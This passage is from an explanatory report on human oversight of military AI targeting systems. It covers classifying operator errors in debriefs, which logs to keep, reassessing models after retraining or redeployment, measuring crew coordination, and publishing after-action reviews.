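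The findings then have to reach someone who can act on them. According to Gu and colleagues, military debriefs typically sort errors into perception, decision-making and execution, which helps to identify who that is. Suppose the airfield system shoots down a friendly delivery drone:

- Perception: the operator never noticed the flight schedule in the corner of the screen, so designers should move it.
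- Decision-making: the operator saw the schedule but assumed that the software had already checked it, so instructors should teach what the software does and doesn't check.
- Execution: the operator sent a stop command that arrived too late, so the programme should tighten the requirement for the link and test it under the same conditions.

In all three cases, testers should add the incident to their trials so that they can check the remedy.

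Engineers who retrain the model on operational data also should not assume that every approved label is correct, or they will teach the model the errors that operators missed. One of the imaginary operators in the fog trial accepted 17 of 20 wrong labels, and all 17 would enter the training data as correct. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of practices drawn up with 49 specialists, recommends that people review feedback data before anyone uses it for an update.

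### What to record, and why to decide at the start

The AutoPractices Project recommends logging the targeting process, with stricter documentation for riskier uses. It also proposes an equivalent of an airliner's "black box" that would preserve information about malfunctions and the viewpoints of the people involved. At the airfield, reviewers would need at least these records:

| Record | What reviewers can learn from it |
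|---|---|
| What the screen showed, and when | Whether the operator could have known that the object was friendly |
| Sensor data behind the label | Whether the evidence supported the label |
| Options available and the one chosen, including no response | Whether the operator made a choice or ran out of time |
| Times of the alert, the command and its arrival at the launcher | Whether a correct decision came too late |
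| Other alerts and tasks at that moment | Whether the operator was overloaded |
| Model version, settings and advance limits | Which software made the error, and who else is using it |
| A short interview soon afterwards | What the operator believed |

Without these records, a log might show only that an alert appeared, nobody objected and the interceptor launched after 40 seconds. The operator could have studied the object and agreed with the software, or been dealing with another alert the whole time.

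Programmes have to specify at the start which records to keep, because many cannot be recovered later. Suppose an operator sends a stop command two seconds after launch, but the console's clock runs five seconds behind the launcher's. The records will show the command three seconds before launch, and reviewers will blame the link when the operator decided too late. Engineers can prevent this by giving both machines a common clock. The contract also has to give the force access to the supplier's logs and require the supplier to keep old versions of the model, or nobody will be able to rerun the version that failed.

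Designers must also decide how much detail to keep. The Minecraft tool logs changes, such as a new position or action, instead of recording everything at fixed intervals, which keeps the file small enough to analyse easily. But an operator who stares at a confusing screen for 20 seconds without touching anything may produce no event. A screen recording would at least show what was on the screen.

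*A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025) calls for forces to keep logs and records of key decisions from planning through deployment, and to name who is responsible for each task. A reviewer who finds a badly chosen confidence threshold could then learn who set it and why.

### When the model or the theatre changes

Approvals rest on tests of a particular model with particular users in particular conditions. Retraining changes the model, so the old results may no longer apply, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose the old airfield model mislabels 20 alerts in 1,000, mostly birds, and the operators have learned to catch 18 of them. A retrained model mislabels only 10, but these are friendly drones, and the operators catch 4. The software now makes half as many errors, but six get past the operators instead of two.

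Moving an unchanged model to a new location can cause the same problem. Hills may shorten the radar's warning time, local drones may look unlike those in the training data, and different rules of engagement may require an extra check. Conditions in one place can also gradually diverge from the training data, which engineers call data drift. Assaad and Hepworth suggest recertifying models to catch it. Boardman and McNeish consider debriefs particularly important after retraining or a move. The AutoPractices Project recommends a new review and new tests whenever the training data or the system's architecture changes.

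Reassessing a system during a campaign is hard. The trial of whether operators notice a failed camera needed 59 attempts without a miss. Four operators at a forward base could do about 15 each, but they also have to guard the base, and the trial covers only one requirement. Some systems may collect data and retrain repeatedly in the field, in what a contributor to the AutoPractices Project calls "tiny AI lifecycles". Updating one system can also affect others that use its output. Boardman and McNeish still consider rapid reassessment necessary for people to keep control. NATO's summary of the symposium where they spoke warns that human factors could become "the first victim of speed (again)".

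Good logs can make reassessment faster. Engineers could run last month's alerts through the new model overnight and list every label that changed. The old version would stay in service while operators practised on those cases. This comparison would catch many new errors, but not errors on objects absent from the logs, and it would not show how an enemy might adapt. Until fuller trials were complete, a commander could restrict the new model to conditions that the logs covered well.

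### Measuring a crew in service

Records of individual operators can miss a loss of control caused by poor coordination between them. Suppose three operators share nine surveillance drones. Each has a moderate workload and understands their own screen, but one drone flies unattended for four minutes because each operator thinks another is watching it.

van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Team Metrics*, therefore argue for measures of teamwork, coordination and readiness in crews that control several uncrewed aircraft. The researchers, from Dutch aerospace and defence institutes and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, want these measures to help ensure that teams keep adequate oversight of autonomous systems.

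Capotorto et al. note that observation, self-reports and performance scores often don't show how teamwork changes from moment to moment. Some researchers instead measure physiological synchrony, the extent to which teammates' heartbeats or other bodily signals rise and fall together.

The evidence for synchrony as a measure of teamwork is mixed. Verdiere, Albert and colleagues (2020) cite one study that found synchrony did not predict how well teammates coordinated their joystick movements. Another, with 24 teams, linked synchrony in the timing of heartbeats to group performance and to shared trust in technology. Two people who believe the same false label might still be highly synchronized, so a commander should not treat high synchrony as a sign of control.

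Researchers can collect measurements during realistic exercises. At Fort Campbell in November 2021, a team tested a system that could support about 200 real ground and air vehicles, plus simulated ones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) uses performance data from the two people who commanded the swarm in shifts, which is too small a sample to establish what is normal for other crews.

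Simple measures from the logs may be more useful for now. A force could track how long each aircraft goes without attention, how often a teammate confirms a handover, and how quickly one person's warning changes what another does. These measures would have revealed the unattended drone, and reviewers could replay the four minutes with the crew to find out why nobody was watching it.

### Whether forces publish their reviews

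Neither Boardman and McNeish nor the AutoPractices Project identifies a defence force that routinely publishes after-action reviews of its AI systems. The public usually sees inquiries into disasters instead, such as the RAF's summary of the Tornado shootdown or the US Navy's redacted report on the Gettysburg.

Forces have good reason to keep some findings secret, since an enemy could exploit a list of objects that a model mislabels. But they could publish how many decisions they reviewed, how often operators lacked time or information, and what they changed as a result. Boardman and McNeish list sharing information with civil society as a possible step after deployment, to build confidence. According to the AutoPractices Project, no transparency standards yet exist for the design, data and models involved, so forces willing to publish would have no common format to follow.
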